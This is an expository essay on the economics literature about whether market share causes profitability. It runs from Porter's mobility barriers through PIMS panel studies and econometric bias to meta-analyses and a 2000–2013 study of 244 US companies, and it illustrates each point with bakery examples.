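Porter argued that industries contain groups of firms with different strategies, and that "mobility barriers" make it hard to move from one group to another. A bakery that makes a supermarket's own-label bread could try to become a national brand, but it would have to spend heavily on advertising and distribution, as the established brands already have, before it sold much bread under its own name. Porter thought that these barriers gave the firms they protected market power even when the industry as a whole was easy to enter.

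He tested the idea on 38 American consumer-goods industries, using returns on shareholders' equity averaged over 1963 to 1965. In each industry, he classed the largest firms, which together made about 30% of sales, as leaders and the rest, except the smallest, as followers. The leaders earned 11.7% on average and the followers 10.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The followers' return was higher by at least half a percentage point in 15 of the industries.

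Leaders earned much higher returns than followers in soap, perfume and soft drinks, where advertising was heavy. Followers earned higher returns in industries such as carpets and footwear, where large scale saved little or firms could specialise. Advertising and economies of scale in production were associated with higher returns for leaders but not for followers, while concentration was associated with significantly lower returns for followers. Porter argued that Demsetz's theory did not explain these differences, and asked whether its supporters would call the large but less profitable firms inefficient.

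These results are a good reason to doubt that luck or efficiency works the same way in every industry. They are weaker evidence about why particular firms became leaders, since Porter had to use size as a rough indicator of strategy. He also accepted that a firm might end up behind a high barrier by luck, and that skilled firms might get there sooner, in which case the barrier would preserve an advantage that began with luck or skill. Porter suggested that Gale and Shepherd might have misread the correlation because they had not measured barriers, so market share may have stood in for barriers in their regressions.

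Imitation can also fail because nobody fully understands what makes a firm successful. *Why Do Firms Differ?* (Organizations and Markets, 2012) describes a model by Steven Lippman and Richard Rumelt in which any firm may pay a fixed cost to enter an industry, but learns how efficient it is only after entering. Inefficient firms leave, and the survivors earn high profits on average, even if all are small and none has market power.

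Suppose it costs $100,000 to open a bakery. One new bakery in four finds a method that will earn profits worth $400,000, and the others close with nothing. A survivor makes four times its investment, but a new entrant can expect only to break even, so other people have no reason to enter even when they can see the survivor's success. This answers Porter's question without assuming market power, but it requires that firms cannot learn the method by watching successful firms or hiring their employees.

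### The price of market share

Richard Rumelt and Robin Wensley applied similar reasoning to market share in a 1981 paper, *In Search of the Market Share Effect*. If a larger share reliably brought more profit, businesses would compete for it through lower prices, more advertising or better service until an extra point of share cost as much as it was worth. Rumelt and Wensley tested this argument on changes within PIMS businesses.

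Suppose ten more points of market share would permanently add $20,000 a year to the profit of any bakery in town. At an interest rate of 10%, that extra profit is worth $200,000 today. A bakery that could win the customers with $50,000 of discounts would gain $150,000. But another bakery would then be willing to offer $60,000, and the bidding would continue until the discounts reached about $200,000. The winner would have a larger share and a higher annual profit, but would be no richer than if it hadn't competed for the customers.

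This argument can hold even if share has real benefits. Scale or market power may raise the winner's profit each year, but the gain has already gone to the customers who received the discounts. Jay Barney made a similar argument in 1986 about the resources that firms need for their strategies. According to Organizations and Markets, Barney concluded that superior performance must then come from luck.

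The gain from buying share disappears completely only if competitors value the share correctly and are equally able to win and use it. Suppose each new restaurant brings a bakery $1,000 of profit at the end of every year that it remains a customer. At a discount rate of 10%, a new customer is worth about $3,330 if 80% of restaurants stay from one year to the next, but about $1,670 if only half stay. If a bakery that keeps 80% of its customers each year competes against several that keep 50%, the others will stop bidding for a new customer at about $1,670. The first can offer slightly more and keep most of the difference of roughly $1,660. It profits from buying share because its customers are more loyal than its rivals', perhaps thanks to better bread.

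Wernerfelt (1986), in *The Relation between Market Share and Profitability*, accepted that gaining share can be a way to earn profit. He thought that nobody could write precise rules for doing this in complex, changing markets, but that a simplified model could serve as a reference point. In such a model, share is worth buying when it costs less than the future profit it will bring to the business buying it. This can happen if rivals are short of cash, are slow to notice the opportunity or have less loyal customers. It can also happen early in a growing market, when many customers have no regular supplier and a business does not have to win them from a rival. But once several businesses recognise the value of early customers, they are likely to bid up the price of those customers too.

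A business may also gain by committing to its output before its rival does. In the two-firm example, suppose the weaker firm fixes its output first and the stronger firm then chooses its most profitable response. The weaker firm's best choice is 20 units. The stronger firm cuts its output to 30, the price is $50, and the weaker firm earns $200 with 40% of the market, compared with $178 and 29% without the commitment. Its share and profit both rise because the stronger firm produces less. If the weaker firm commits to 33.3 units instead, its share rises to 59% but its profit falls to $111. A manager would need to know the firm's costs and how the rival will respond to tell which of these increases in share is worthwhile.

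### Rising concentration and superstar firms

Economists have returned to the dispute between efficiency and market power to explain why a few firms have gained larger shares of many American industries since about 1980. David Autor and colleagues argued in "The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms" (2020) that new technology and global trade had moved sales towards the most productive firms in each industry. These "superstar" firms have high profit margins and spend a smaller part of the value they produce on wages. This is close to Demsetz's argument that better firms grow at the expense of others.

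In an article on market power published the same year, Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup of American firms, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21% of that cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median firm's markup hardly changed. The average rose because firms with high markups raised them further and gained market share.

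Higher margins at large firms are consistent with either explanation. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example both start with unit costs of $40. The price is $60 and each has half the market. If one firm cuts its cost to $20, its share rises to 71% and the average margin, weighted by sales, rises from 33% of the price to 52%. The price falls to $53.30. If the two firms merge instead and their costs stay at $40, the margin rises to only 43%, but the price rises to $70 and total output falls from 40 units to 30. The changes in price and output distinguish the two cases better than the size of the margin does.

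Sharat Ganapati (2021) made this kind of comparison with American census data from 1972 to 2012. Productivity and output tended to grow faster in industries that became more concentrated, and prices there did not rise more than elsewhere. This supports the efficiency explanation, at least on average. Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found that concentration was associated with tougher price competition and more productive leading firms in the 1990s, but with higher prices, less investment and slower productivity growth after 2000. They attributed the later pattern to weaker competition and higher barriers to entry.

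How the market is defined also affects these results. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that concentration rose between 1990 and 2014 when they treated the United States as one market, but fell when they measured it locally. A national chain that opens a shop in a new town can increase its share of national sales while giving the town's customers another place to shop.

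## Studies of the same businesses over time

Comparing different businesses over one period cannot separate the effect of market share from factors that raise both share and profitability, such as a good product or luck. A panel study, which follows the same businesses over several periods, can control for some of these factors. In the 1980s, researchers who used PIMS data this way found that share affected ROI much less than the 1975 correlation had suggested, or not at all. Others objected that the new methods hid a real effect.

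### Bias in the cross-sectional slope

Suppose a business's ROI depends on its market share, S, on an unobserved factor, U, and on an error, e, which stands for everything else that affects ROI:

ROI = βS + γU + e

The researcher wants to know β, the number of points by which ROI would rise if share rose by one point and nothing else changed. The effect of one more unit of U is γ. Without data on U, the researcher can only fit a line to ROI and share. If e is unrelated to share, the slope of that line will be:

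β + γ × Cov(S, U) / Var(S)

The variance, Var(S), measures how much share varies between businesses, and the covariance, Cov(S, U), measures how much share and U rise together. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the extra U that typically goes with one more point of share.

Suppose bread quality is rated on a ten-point scale, and each extra point of quality raises a bakery's ROI by 4 percentage points. Suppose also that a bakery with 10 more percentage points of market share typically has bread that is one point better, which is 0.1 points of quality per point of share. If each point of share itself adds 0.1 points of ROI, the slope of ROI on share in a survey of bakeries will be 0.1 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as the PIMS slope of 1975. Ten more points of share will go with 5 more points of ROI, of which 1 comes from share and 4 come from better bread.

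The slope would also be 0.5 if share had no effect and γ were 5, or if β were 0.5 and quality were unrelated to share. The bias can be negative. Some owners care more about growth than profit and keep their prices low, so they have large shares and poor returns. If there are many of them, the slope will understate β.

### Removing a constant factor

If U stays the same from one year to the next, a researcher can remove it without measuring it. Subtracting the first year's equation from the second year's gives:

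change in ROI = β × change in S + change in e

γU cancels because it was the same in both years. Economists call this method first differencing. The table applies it to two bakeries that follow the example above.

| Bakery | Quality in both years | Share, year 1 | Share, year 2 | ROI, year 1 | ROI, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bread | 5 | 20% | 24% | 15% | 15.4% |
| Better bread | 7 | 40% | 38% | 25% | 24.8% |

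In the first year, the bakery with better bread has 20 more points of share and 10 more points of ROI than the other, a slope of 0.5 points of ROI per point of share. When the other bakery gains 4 points of share, its ROI rises by only 0.4 points, and when the bakery with better bread loses 2 points of share, its ROI falls by 0.2 points. Both changes give the true effect of 0.1.

Arellano (2009), in *Static Panel Data Models*, illustrates the method with a classic study of farms. Farmers with good soil hire more workers, so comparing different farms overstates how much the extra workers add to output. Following each farm from year to year removes the soil's effect. Rainfall still varies, but it does not bias the estimate if farmers cannot predict it when they hire.

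Market share is a harder case because managers don't set it before the year begins. It depends on customers' choices during the year, and an unexpected event that attracts customers may also raise profit. Suppose the bakery with ordinary bread gained its 4 points of share because it improved its recipe by one point on the quality scale. Its ROI would rise by 4.4 points, and the estimate from the study of changes would be 1.1 points of ROI per point of share, eleven times the true effect.

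Reinvested profit can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose eight of the sixteen equal bakeries in the earlier example of luck earn 20% in the first year and reinvest it, while the other eight earn nothing. The lucky bakeries' shares rise from 6.25% to about 6.8%, but their average ROI should fall to about 10% in the second year, because each year's luck is independent. The other eight bakeries' shares drop to about 5.7%, and their average ROI should rise from zero to about 10%. A study of these changes would find that ROI falls when share rises, even though share has no effect on profit here.

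### Using last year's ROI

Some unobserved factors fade. A good manager retires, or competitors copy a recipe. Suppose a fraction ρ of the unobserved effect on ROI survives from each year to the next. Last year's unobserved effect was last year's ROI minus the part due to last year's share, so a researcher can write:

ROI this year = β × share this year + ρ × (ROI last year − β × share last year) + new disturbance

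If a bakery's market share was 20 points above average last year and its ROI was 10 points above average, a β of 0.1 means that share accounts for 2 of the 10 points of ROI and unobserved factors account for the other 8. If ρ is 0.6, about 4.8 of those 8 points should remain this year. Last year's ROI (lagged ROI) therefore stands in for a persistent factor that nobody has measured. When ρ is 1, the equation becomes the first-difference equation.

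A new disturbance that raises share and ROI in the same year will still bias the estimate. Researchers may also disagree about what lagged ROI represents. Suppose a regression estimates coefficients of 0.1 on share and 0.6 on lagged ROI. If lagged ROI only stands in for unobserved factors, 10 more points of share add 1 point to ROI. If profit itself leads to more profit, for example because a bakery spends it on better ovens, the same gain in share would leave ROI 1 point higher in the first year, 1.6 points higher in the second and eventually 2.5 points higher.

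### The first tests

In a 1981 paper, Rumelt and Wensley examined how share and ROI changed within PIMS businesses. Once they allowed for chance events that affected both, they found no sign that share directly affected ROI. This result is consistent with the view that share is worthless, but also with their own argument that the cost of winning share cancels its benefits. Wensley wrote in 1982 that their work had revealed serious problems in attaching importance to the coefficients of individual factors.

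Jacobson and Aaker (1985), in *Is market share all that it's cracked up to be?*, used the PIMS database to separate the causal part of the correlation from the spurious part. According to de Wit and Steyn, the paper included lagged ROI to account for common causes such as the quality of management. Jacobson and Aaker found that a large proportion of the association was spurious, and that the direct effect of share was much smaller than earlier studies indicated. They thought managers were paying too much attention to share and too little to other fundamentals. De Wit and Steyn listed the paper among studies that found no meaningful relationship, but this overstates its result, since it reported a smaller effect rather than none.

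Most of the evidence on both sides came from PIMS. In *Discontinuities, Value Delivery, and the Share-Return Association*, Anterasian and Phillips (1988) therefore compared 396 PIMS businesses with 1,046 businesses in the FTC data, which competed in 141 markets between 1974 and 1977. They estimated separate models for consumer durables, other consumer goods and capital goods, and allowed share, profit and other factors to affect one another over time. Share never had a significant positive effect on later profit. The two databases had different owners and definitions, so a fault in the PIMS questionnaire is unlikely to explain this result. However, four years may be too short to detect a benefit that builds slowly.

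Anterasian and Phillips thought the correlation came from businesses' skill at giving customers something they valued at a cost that allowed a profit. They also studied "discontinuities", such as sudden changes in technology, regulation or competition, which tended to reduce the shares and profits of established businesses. In some samples, more profitable businesses coped better with these changes and fared better on share, possibly because they had more money to spend on adapting, in which case profit would be affecting share.

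De Wit and Steyn took a simpler approach and correlated each South African company's share with its own ROI over up to eleven years. Of the 26 companies in their tables, 12 had positive correlations and 14 had negative ones. The correlations were significantly positive for Foschini, Spitz and Grand Bazaars, and significantly negative for Pepkor and Amrel. These mixed results don't support a general rule. But business conditions fluctuated widely in those years, and a correlation over eleven years can easily reflect a boom or a recession that affected a company's share and ROI for separate reasons.

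### Jacobson's 1988 test

Lagged ROI cannot account for a surprise that raises share and profit in the same year. Jacobson tried to solve this problem in *Distinguishing among Competing Theories of the Market Share Effect* (1988) by estimating a reduced form. This equation leaves out the current relationship between share and profit and predicts profitability from factors that do not depend on it, such as earlier results.

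In a simple version, businesses keep a fraction θ of any lead in share from one year to the next. Combining this with the equation for lagged ROI, we can predict this year's ROI from last year's ROI and share. The coefficient on last year's share is β × (θ − ρ). If β is 0.5, θ is 0.95 and ρ is 0.6, the coefficient is 0.175, and if β is zero, so is the coefficient. A new recipe this year cannot distort the estimate, because it cannot have affected last year's figures.

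Jacobson's share coefficients were indistinguishable from zero, as they should be if share has no direct effect. He concluded that the correlation came mainly from unobserved factors that influenced share and ROI at the same time and had a lasting effect on ROI. He could see no model with a substantial share effect that fitted his results.

This is stronger evidence than a small coefficient on current share, but any test of this kind has two limitations. In the simple version, the coefficient would also be zero if θ and ρ were equal, however large β was. A coefficient can also be indistinguishable from zero because the estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.1, a researcher could not distinguish a coefficient of 0.175 from zero, even though it would imply the full 1975 slope.

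### The 1990 exchange

Jacobson extended his criticism to other supposed causes of profit in *Unobservable Effects and Business Performance* (1990). He suggested that corporate culture, access to scarce resources, management skill and luck might be the main causes of success, although most studies ignored them. Using PIMS data, he found that leaving them out exaggerated the effects of strategy. In his view, the problem was widespread enough to invalidate many published conclusions.

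The same issue of the journal *Marketing Science* carried Robert Buzzell's *Commentary on “Unobservable Effects and Business Performance”* and a commentary by William Boulding subtitled "Do Fixed Effects Matter?". Jacobson's reply followed. Fixed effects are the influences of unobserved factors that stay constant for each business, such as a good location.

Whether a factor is fixed or fades over time affects the choice of method. Suppose two bakeries each had an ROI of 25% last year, one because its bread is always excellent and the other because a competitor's oven broke down. A regression that includes lagged ROI treats the two alike, although only the bakery with excellent bread is likely to earn 25% again. If bakeries with excellent bread also tend to have large shares, the estimated effect of share will include part of the effect of quality. First differencing would remove a constant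 difference in quality but would not fully remove one that fades.

The exchange was also relevant to the dispute over whether there are general laws of business success. *The model by Phillips, Chang, and Buzzell revisited* (Hildebrandt and Temme, 2004) reports that supporters of the resource-based view, which attributes success to each firm's particular characteristics, hold that no such laws exist. Anterasian and Phillips had complained that explanations based on luck or management skill gave practitioners little guidance, which may be true but does not make market share a better explanation.

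### When share still brings a benefit

Boulding and Richard Staelin then looked for conditions in which a large share might raise profits. Their paper *Environment, Market Share, and Market Power* (1990) used PIMS data and controlled for unobserved factors. They estimated separate equations for average price and average cost to see whether share raised a business's prices or lowered its costs. Each equation included the previous year's share, the change in share and market conditions, and allowed the effect of share to vary with those conditions.

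They found that businesses with large shares had no extra market power unless their buyers had little power. A bakery that is the largest supplier in town may be able to raise its prices if it sells to two hundred small cafés, but probably not if it sells mainly to two supermarket chains, because either chain could take away half its trade. Market conditions and changes in share affected price and cost more than the existing level of share did.

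Boulding and Staelin also calculated the share at which each business would earn the most profit. For most businesses in their sample, profit did not always rise as share steadily increased. They took this as evidence that "more market share is not always better".

A second study, *A Look on the Cost Side* (Boulding and Staelin, 1993), examined average costs in purchasing, production and marketing. Its model allowed for unobserved factors that were fixed, random or gradually fading. Boulding and Staelin found that a large share could often lead to lower average costs, but the effect depended greatly on the business's environment. This result is more favourable to share than Jacobson's 1988 result. It supports a benefit in some markets, but not a rule that every business should grow.

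Such differences between businesses also make a single panel estimate harder to interpret. Arellano points out that if the effect of a factor varies, a regression on changes generally does not give the average effect, because it gives more weight to businesses where the factor changes most. Suppose one more point of share adds 0.4 points of ROI in half of all bakeries and nothing in the rest, so the average effect is 0.2. If changes in share have nine times the variance in the bakeries that do not benefit, the regression will give those bakeries nine times the weight and produce an estimate of only 0.04.

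### How differencing can hide an effect

Markus Christen and Hubert Gatignon replied to the sceptics by testing the sceptics' methods on simulated businesses. They chose the true effect of share on profit, generated data from it and checked whether each method recovered it. Farris and Moore, who published the work in their 2004 book on PIMS, report that the common first-differencing methods underestimated the true relationship.

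Errors in measuring share can produce this result. A business may misjudge the size of its market one year and correct itself the next, so its recorded share contains random noise. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, explains that a simple regression then recovers only a fraction of the true effect, equal to the variance of the true figures divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. Hausman calls the tendency of estimates to come out too small the "Iron Law of Econometrics".

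Suppose true share has a variance of 1 across businesses and a correlation of 0.95 from one year to the next. Each year's measured share also contains independent error with a variance of 0.05. A regression on levels of share captures 1 / 1.05, or about 95%, of the true effect. The true year-to-year change has a variance of only 2 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.1, because most businesses' shares hardly move. The error in that change has a variance of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, because both years' errors contribute. A regression on changes therefore captures 0.1 / 0.2, or 50%, of the effect. If the true effect were 0.5, the estimate would be about 0.48 using levels, leaving aside any common causes, and 0.25 using changes.

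The loss is greater when share is more stable. With the same noise, differencing would keep 80% of the effect if the correlation between years were 0.8, but only 17% if it were 0.99. Griliches and Hausman (1984) noted in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* that studies of changes within the same units often gave results that seemed too low and were statistically insignificant, and that researchers often blamed measurement error.

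Arellano describes research by Bover and Watson, who used data on 5,649 Spanish firms from 1986 to 1996 to estimate how a firm's cash holdings rise with its sales. The elasticity was 0.72 in levels and 0.45 in first differences. A researcher who ignored measurement error would have concluded that unobserved differences between firms had inflated the first figure. But when Bover and Watson allowed for both unobserved differences and errors in measuring sales, the estimate was 0.99, so the first figure had been too low.

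One way to correct for noise in the share figures is to use figures from other years. A business's share in the first year may help predict how its true share will change between the second and third, and the noise in the first year's figure is unrelated to the noise in the later ones. But if share moves at random, its past level will not predict its changes. Share in a later year would still predict them, but a researcher can't safely use it if profit affects later share.

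Comparing years that are further apart also helps. If true share in the numerical example moves back towards the average at a steady rate, the correlation between the first and fourth years is about 0.86. A regression on the change over those three years would keep about 74% of the effect instead of 50%. But management and products also have more time to change.

Noise in measured share can explain a reduced effect more easily than the absence of one. In the example, the noise would need a variance of 0.45 to shrink a true effect of 0.5 to 0.05. If the true shares of different businesses had a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error in a single year's share would be nearly 7 points. Businesses may occasionally have made errors that large, but it is hard to believe that most did so every year. Noise in ROI does not bias the slope if it is unrelated to share, but it makes the estimate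 less precise, so a researcher is more likely to miss a moderate effect.

A specialist that always counts only sourdough as its market overstates its share every year, but differencing removes the overstatement if it is constant. Bookkeeping errors can inflate the estimate. When the bakery in the earlier example recorded January's deliveries in December, its share appeared to rise by 1 point and its ROI by 10, and both would fall back the next year. In a study of changes, these movements would look like a very large effect of share.

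### Benefits that arrive after the cost

A study of annual changes may also measure the cost of gaining share before the benefit appears. Suppose the bakery in the earlier example keeps its price cut for only one year. Its share by loaves rises from 16% to 20%, while its ROI falls from 15% to 10%. The next year it restores the old price and keeps half of the extra sales. It now sells 90,000 loaves, with a share of 18% and an ROI of 25%.

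Share rises and ROI falls in the first of these changes, and the reverse happens in the second. A regression on the two annual changes would give share a negative effect on profit, even though the bakery ended with more of both than it started with. If all the new customers had left when the price went back up, the owner would only have lost money. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs several years of data after the gain in share and a record of how the business achieved it.

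### Regressing ROI on its own components

In 1992, Farris, Parry and Ailawadi pointed out that the factors Jacobson and Aaker had held equal in their 1985 model included components of ROI itself. They concluded that this was why Jacobson and Aaker had found such a small effect of share.

Suppose two bakeries each sell $2 of bread for every dollar of capital. The smaller one spends 40% of its revenue on flour and has a profit margin of 7.5%, so its ROI is 15%. The larger one's market share is 10 points higher, which gets it a discount that reduces its flour spending to 38% of revenue. If its other costs are the same percentage of revenue as the smaller bakery's, its margin is 9.5% and its ROI is 19%, so share has raised ROI by 4 points. But if a regression also includes flour spending as a percentage of revenue, the coefficient on share will not include this gain, because the regression compares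 bakeries that spend the same percentage on flour.

The objection matters because share seems to be related to ROI mainly through such costs, as in the 1975 comparison. Farris, Parry and Webster confirmed this for 2,124 PIMS businesses in *Accounting for the Market Share-ROI Relationship*. They also warned against adding up components as if each had a constant effect. For example, if sales per dollar of capital rise from $2 to $3, ROI rises by 7.5 points in a business with a 7.5% margin but by 20 points in one with a 20% margin.

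Jacobson and Aaker replied in *Composite Dependent Variables and the Market Share Effect* (1993). They accepted that their 1985 model was subject to this bias, but argued that their critics had measured it incorrectly, because the separate equations for the components did not follow from the original model. They estimated versions without the problem and proposed a way to study the components while controlling for unobserved factors.

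Removing the components from the regression does not settle the cause either. If the larger bakery spends a smaller part of its revenue on flour because its better bread sells at a higher price, a regression that leaves out the flour bill would count an effect of quality as an effect of market share. The accounting critique is therefore a good reason to distrust the low 1985 estimate, but it does not show that a higher one would be right or that the whole correlation is arithmetic. Bhattacharya and colleagues, whose 2022 panel study used later data, argue that market share is not itself a component of profit, because it depends on competitors' sales as well as the firm's own.

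Studying the components of profitability can also help identify the unobserved factors. For example, a skilled buyer would lower purchasing costs, and a popular brand would raise the selling price. Ailawadi, Farris and Parry (1999), in *Market share and ROI*, returned to how these unobserved factors affect the relationship between market share and profitability.

### Later estimates and common ground

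The German researchers Annacker and Hildebrandt analysed annual PIMS data in *Unobservable effects in structural models of business performance* (2002). They used a system of equations in which product quality could affect profitability both directly and through other factors, and added unobserved factors step by step. The effects of quality and market share both remained significant after they controlled for persistent unobserved factors.

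Hildebrandt and Temme revisited Phillips, Chang and Buzzell's 1983 study of how quality and market share affect profit. The 1983 study used data from two points in time, while Hildebrandt and Temme used six years of PIMS data and controlled for several types of unobserved factor. They observed that the strong relationships found in earlier research had disappeared in only a few studies, and argued that the methods used in some of those studies might explain the disappearance.

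These two studies weaken the claim that market share has no effect on profitability once researchers control for unobserved factors. But they have an author and a database in common, so they don't independently confirm each other. A significant effect may also be much smaller than the original correlation, and controls for persistent factors do not remove the effect of a new product that raises share and profit in the same year.

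Researchers on both sides of this debate accepted that share and ROI are correlated and that unobserved factors could account for part of the correlation. Those who still found a benefit from share had tried to remove these factors, so their results don't support reading the 1975 slope as the effect of gaining share on ROI. The two sides still disagreed about how much of the effect remained. Boulding and Staelin's results suggest that this depends on the market, particularly on the power of the buyers.

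## Meta-analyses and tests of the causal channels

By the early 1990s, published estimates of the effect of market share on ROI ranged from zero to half a percentage point for each point of share. Some researchers pooled these estimates in a meta-analysis, averaging them on a common scale and looking for patterns in how they differed. Others later measured possible channels through which share might affect profit, such as market power and perceived quality.

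### What averaging corrects

Averaging studies reduces their random errors but not an error they share. Suppose the true elasticity of a bakery's ROI with respect to market share is 0.05, so that a 1% larger share raises ROI by 0.05%, but surveys that ignore bread quality overstate the elasticity by 0.10 on average. One small survey might yield an estimate of 0.30 and another zero. The average of a hundred such surveys would be very close to 0.15, three times the true effect, and its small standard error would make it look reliable.

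*Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Meta-Analyses* (2017) recommends asking how many studies would still show a worthwhile effect after correcting for a given amount of bias from unmeasured factors. Suppose five studies report elasticities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, and a manager cares only about effects of at least 0.10. Four of the studies meet that threshold, but if common causes had added 0.12 to each estimate, only one would still meet it after correction.

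A meta-analysis can indicate how much a factor matters if some studies measured it and others didn't. If the elasticity is 0.05 in surveys that rate the bread and 0.15 in those that don't, the gap suggests that quality accounts for much of the relationship. But a meta-analysis can't reveal the effect of a factor that every study left out.

Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, list two other sources of error. One is combining estimates of different things. For example, if a bakery grows from 20% to 30% of its market while the leader shrinks from 40% to 30%, its share rises by 50%, but its share relative to the leader doubles. The same gain in profit therefore gives a smaller elasticity for relative share. The other is publication bias, which arises when researchers and reviewers prefer statistically significant results.

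Imprecise estimates and publication bias can greatly distort the average in a meta-analysis. Korkames and colleagues examined 496 estimates of how a brand's sales respond to its advertising in the short term. The simple average elasticity was 0.09. It fell to 0.02 or 0.004, depending on the weighting method, when they gave more weight to precise estimates, and to 0.0008 when they also corrected for publication bias. The corrected figures were closer to the results of randomised experiments. Researchers can't check estimates of the effect of market share against such experiments, because they can't assign market shares at random.

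Corrections can also add errors. Most meta-analyses give more weight to studies with small standard errors, but in observational research the standard error depends partly on the researcher's choices. Someone who treats ten years of results from one bakery as ten unrelated observations will probably report a standard error that is too small. Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, found that an unweighted average sometimes did better than widely used corrections when researchers both understated their standard errors and searched for significant results.

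### From 0.20 to 0.13

David Szymanski, Sundar Bharadwaj and Rajan Varadarajan published the first meta-analysis of market share and profitability in 1993. They collected 276 elasticities from 48 studies and found an average of 0.20, so a business with 1% more share was about 0.2% more profitable. The estimates were smaller in studies that accounted for intangible features of the firm, such as its managers' skill, as one would expect if common causes produced part of the correlation. They were also smaller in studies that used data from outside PIMS. Both patterns suggest that 0.20 overstates the effect of share itself.

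*When Does Market Share Matter?* (Edeling and Himme, 2018) is a later meta-analysis of 863 elasticities from 89 studies published between 1972 and 2017. The average elasticity was 0.132, before any adjustment for differences between the studies. There were almost ten estimates per study, and estimates from the same study usually share data and methods, so the 863 elasticities provide much less independent evidence than 863 estimates from separate studies would.

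The average could have fallen from 0.20 to 0.132 even if market share had not become less valuable, because the later collection covered more countries and included more studies with controls for unobserved factors. Edeling and Himme did find that elasticities had declined in Western Europe, but the trend differed between countries.

*Why Being #1 May Not Be the Best Path to Profitability*, Edeling and Himme's summary for managers, reports that 18% of the elasticities were negative. Some of these must be due to chance, but the estimates also varied with the kind of market. They were higher for firms selling to consumers than for those selling to other businesses, and about 0.07 higher for manufacturers than for service firms. They were lower in the United States than in Western Europe or emerging markets, and lower where the average firm had a very small or very large share. Edeling and Himme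 suggest that niche firms lose their exclusivity as they grow, while large firms cut prices to discourage challengers.

Market growth made no clear difference to the elasticity. This fits poorly with the charts that diversified companies used in the 1970s, which gave special importance to share in fast-growing markets.

Edeling and Himme compared their average with elasticities from other research of 0.72 for customer relationships and 0.33 for brands. They concluded that firms should put 61% of their marketing budgets into customer relationships, 28% into brands and 11% into gaining share. Each percentage is one elasticity divided by the sum of all three. The calculation leaves out the cost of improving customer relationships, brands or share by 1%, which a firm needs to know to set a budget sensibly. It also treats the three as separate, although a bakery that keeps more of its customers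 will usually have a larger share. The figures for brands and customers may also contain the same kinds of bias as the one for share.

### The size of the effect for one business

Suppose a bakery with a 20% market share and an ROI of 12% increases its share to 30%. With an elasticity of 0.132, its ROI would rise by a factor of (30/20)^0.132, or about 1.055, to 12.7%. With the 1993 average elasticity of 0.20, it would rise to 13.0%. With the 1975 PIMS slope, it would rise to about 17%, equivalent to an elasticity of 0.86 in this example.

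The bakery would earn more profit by growing even if its ROI stayed the same. If it has $200,000 of capital and needs another $100,000 to supply the new customers, its annual profit rises from $24,000 to about $38,000. But $12,000 of the increase is the usual 12% return on the extra capital, which the owner might have earned by opening a bakery in another town. If the whole elasticity is causal, the larger share accounts for the other $2,000 a year, less whatever the bakery spends on winning the customers.

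Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse here. The American Marketing Association's *JM Insights in the Classroom* (2019) correctly explains that performance rises by 0.13% when share rises by 1%. *Managers overestimate market share as guarantee for success*, a press release from Kühne Logistics University, instead reports a gain of 0.13 percentage points in profit for each percentage point of share. By that figure, the bakery's ROI would rise by 1.3 points instead of 0.7.

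### Following 244 companies

Bhattacharya and colleagues studied both how strongly market share and profit are related and why. They followed 244 companies listed in the United States from 2000 to 2013, for a total of 3,058 annual observations. The companies were mostly large, and on average they had $13.8 billion in assets, were 45 years old, and held just under 7% of their market.

PIMS had let each business define its own market. Bhattacharya and colleagues instead compared the wording of the business descriptions in companies' annual reports and treated up to 50 firms with the most similar descriptions as one market. The method is the same for every company, and a firm's set of competitors can change as its products do. But it leaves private companies out of the market total. As a check, they calculated shares from official industry categories, using national figures that include private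 firms, and again found a positive relationship.

Their main model predicts next year's profit from this year's market share:

log profit next year = α × log share this year + controls + firm effect + year effect + error

Because profit and share are in logarithms, α is an elasticity. The firm effect removes company traits that stay constant over the fourteen years, and the year effect removes changes common to all companies, such as a recession. The controls are total assets, advertising, research spending and market growth. Part of one year's error can persist into the next. Profit is net income rather than ROI, but because the model holds assets constant, α is roughly comparable with an elasticity of return on assets.

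The estimate of α was 0.137, very close to the average in the 2018 meta-analysis. This agreement supports the estimated size of the association. It would be stronger evidence of a causal effect if the older studies were unbiased, because a method that removes bias should then give the same answer. Many of them probably had some bias, so the close match may be partly a coincidence.

Negative profits complicate the result because they have no logarithm. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore added 1 to the absolute value of each profit or loss, took the logarithm and restored the minus sign for losses. With profit in millions of dollars, a company that goes from a loss of $10 million to a profit of $10 million moves by 4.8 on the log scale, while one that doubles its profit from $100 million to $200 million moves by only 0.7. With profit in thousands of dollars, the first change would be 18.4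 and the second still 0.7. Firms that move between profit and loss can therefore strongly influence the estimate, and how strongly depends on the unit in which profit is measured.

### Checks for reverse causation and common causes

Using last year's share rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, since this year's profit cannot affect last year's share. But neither this step nor the firm effect removes the influence of a lasting improvement made during the study period, such as a better recipe.

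Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore added a Gaussian copula correction. It uses the shape of the distribution of market shares to construct an extra term meant to absorb the part of share that moves with unobserved influences on profit. The term was statistically significant, a sign that the model had omitted something relevant. But the elasticity with the correction was 0.159, not significantly different from 0.137, so they concluded that any remaining bias was modest.

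The method is convenient because it needs no outside event that changes share without directly affecting profit. It relies instead on assumptions about the statistical distributions, which may be wrong. The corrected estimate also has a standard error of 0.052, so a true effect of 0.06 or 0.25 would be compatible with it. Finding no significant difference between two estimates this imprecise doesn't rule out a sizeable bias.

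They also compared industries in which a bankrupt competitor had closed with industries in which none had, and again found a positive relationship. This is closer to an experiment, because the surviving firms gain customers without having improved their own products. If one of four bakeries in a town closes, the other three will probably sell more bread. But they will also have one fewer competitor and may be able to raise their prices, however the customers divide among them. The result is therefore some evidence that a firm can profit from share it gains when a rival fails, but weaker evidence about share it has to win from a rival still in business.

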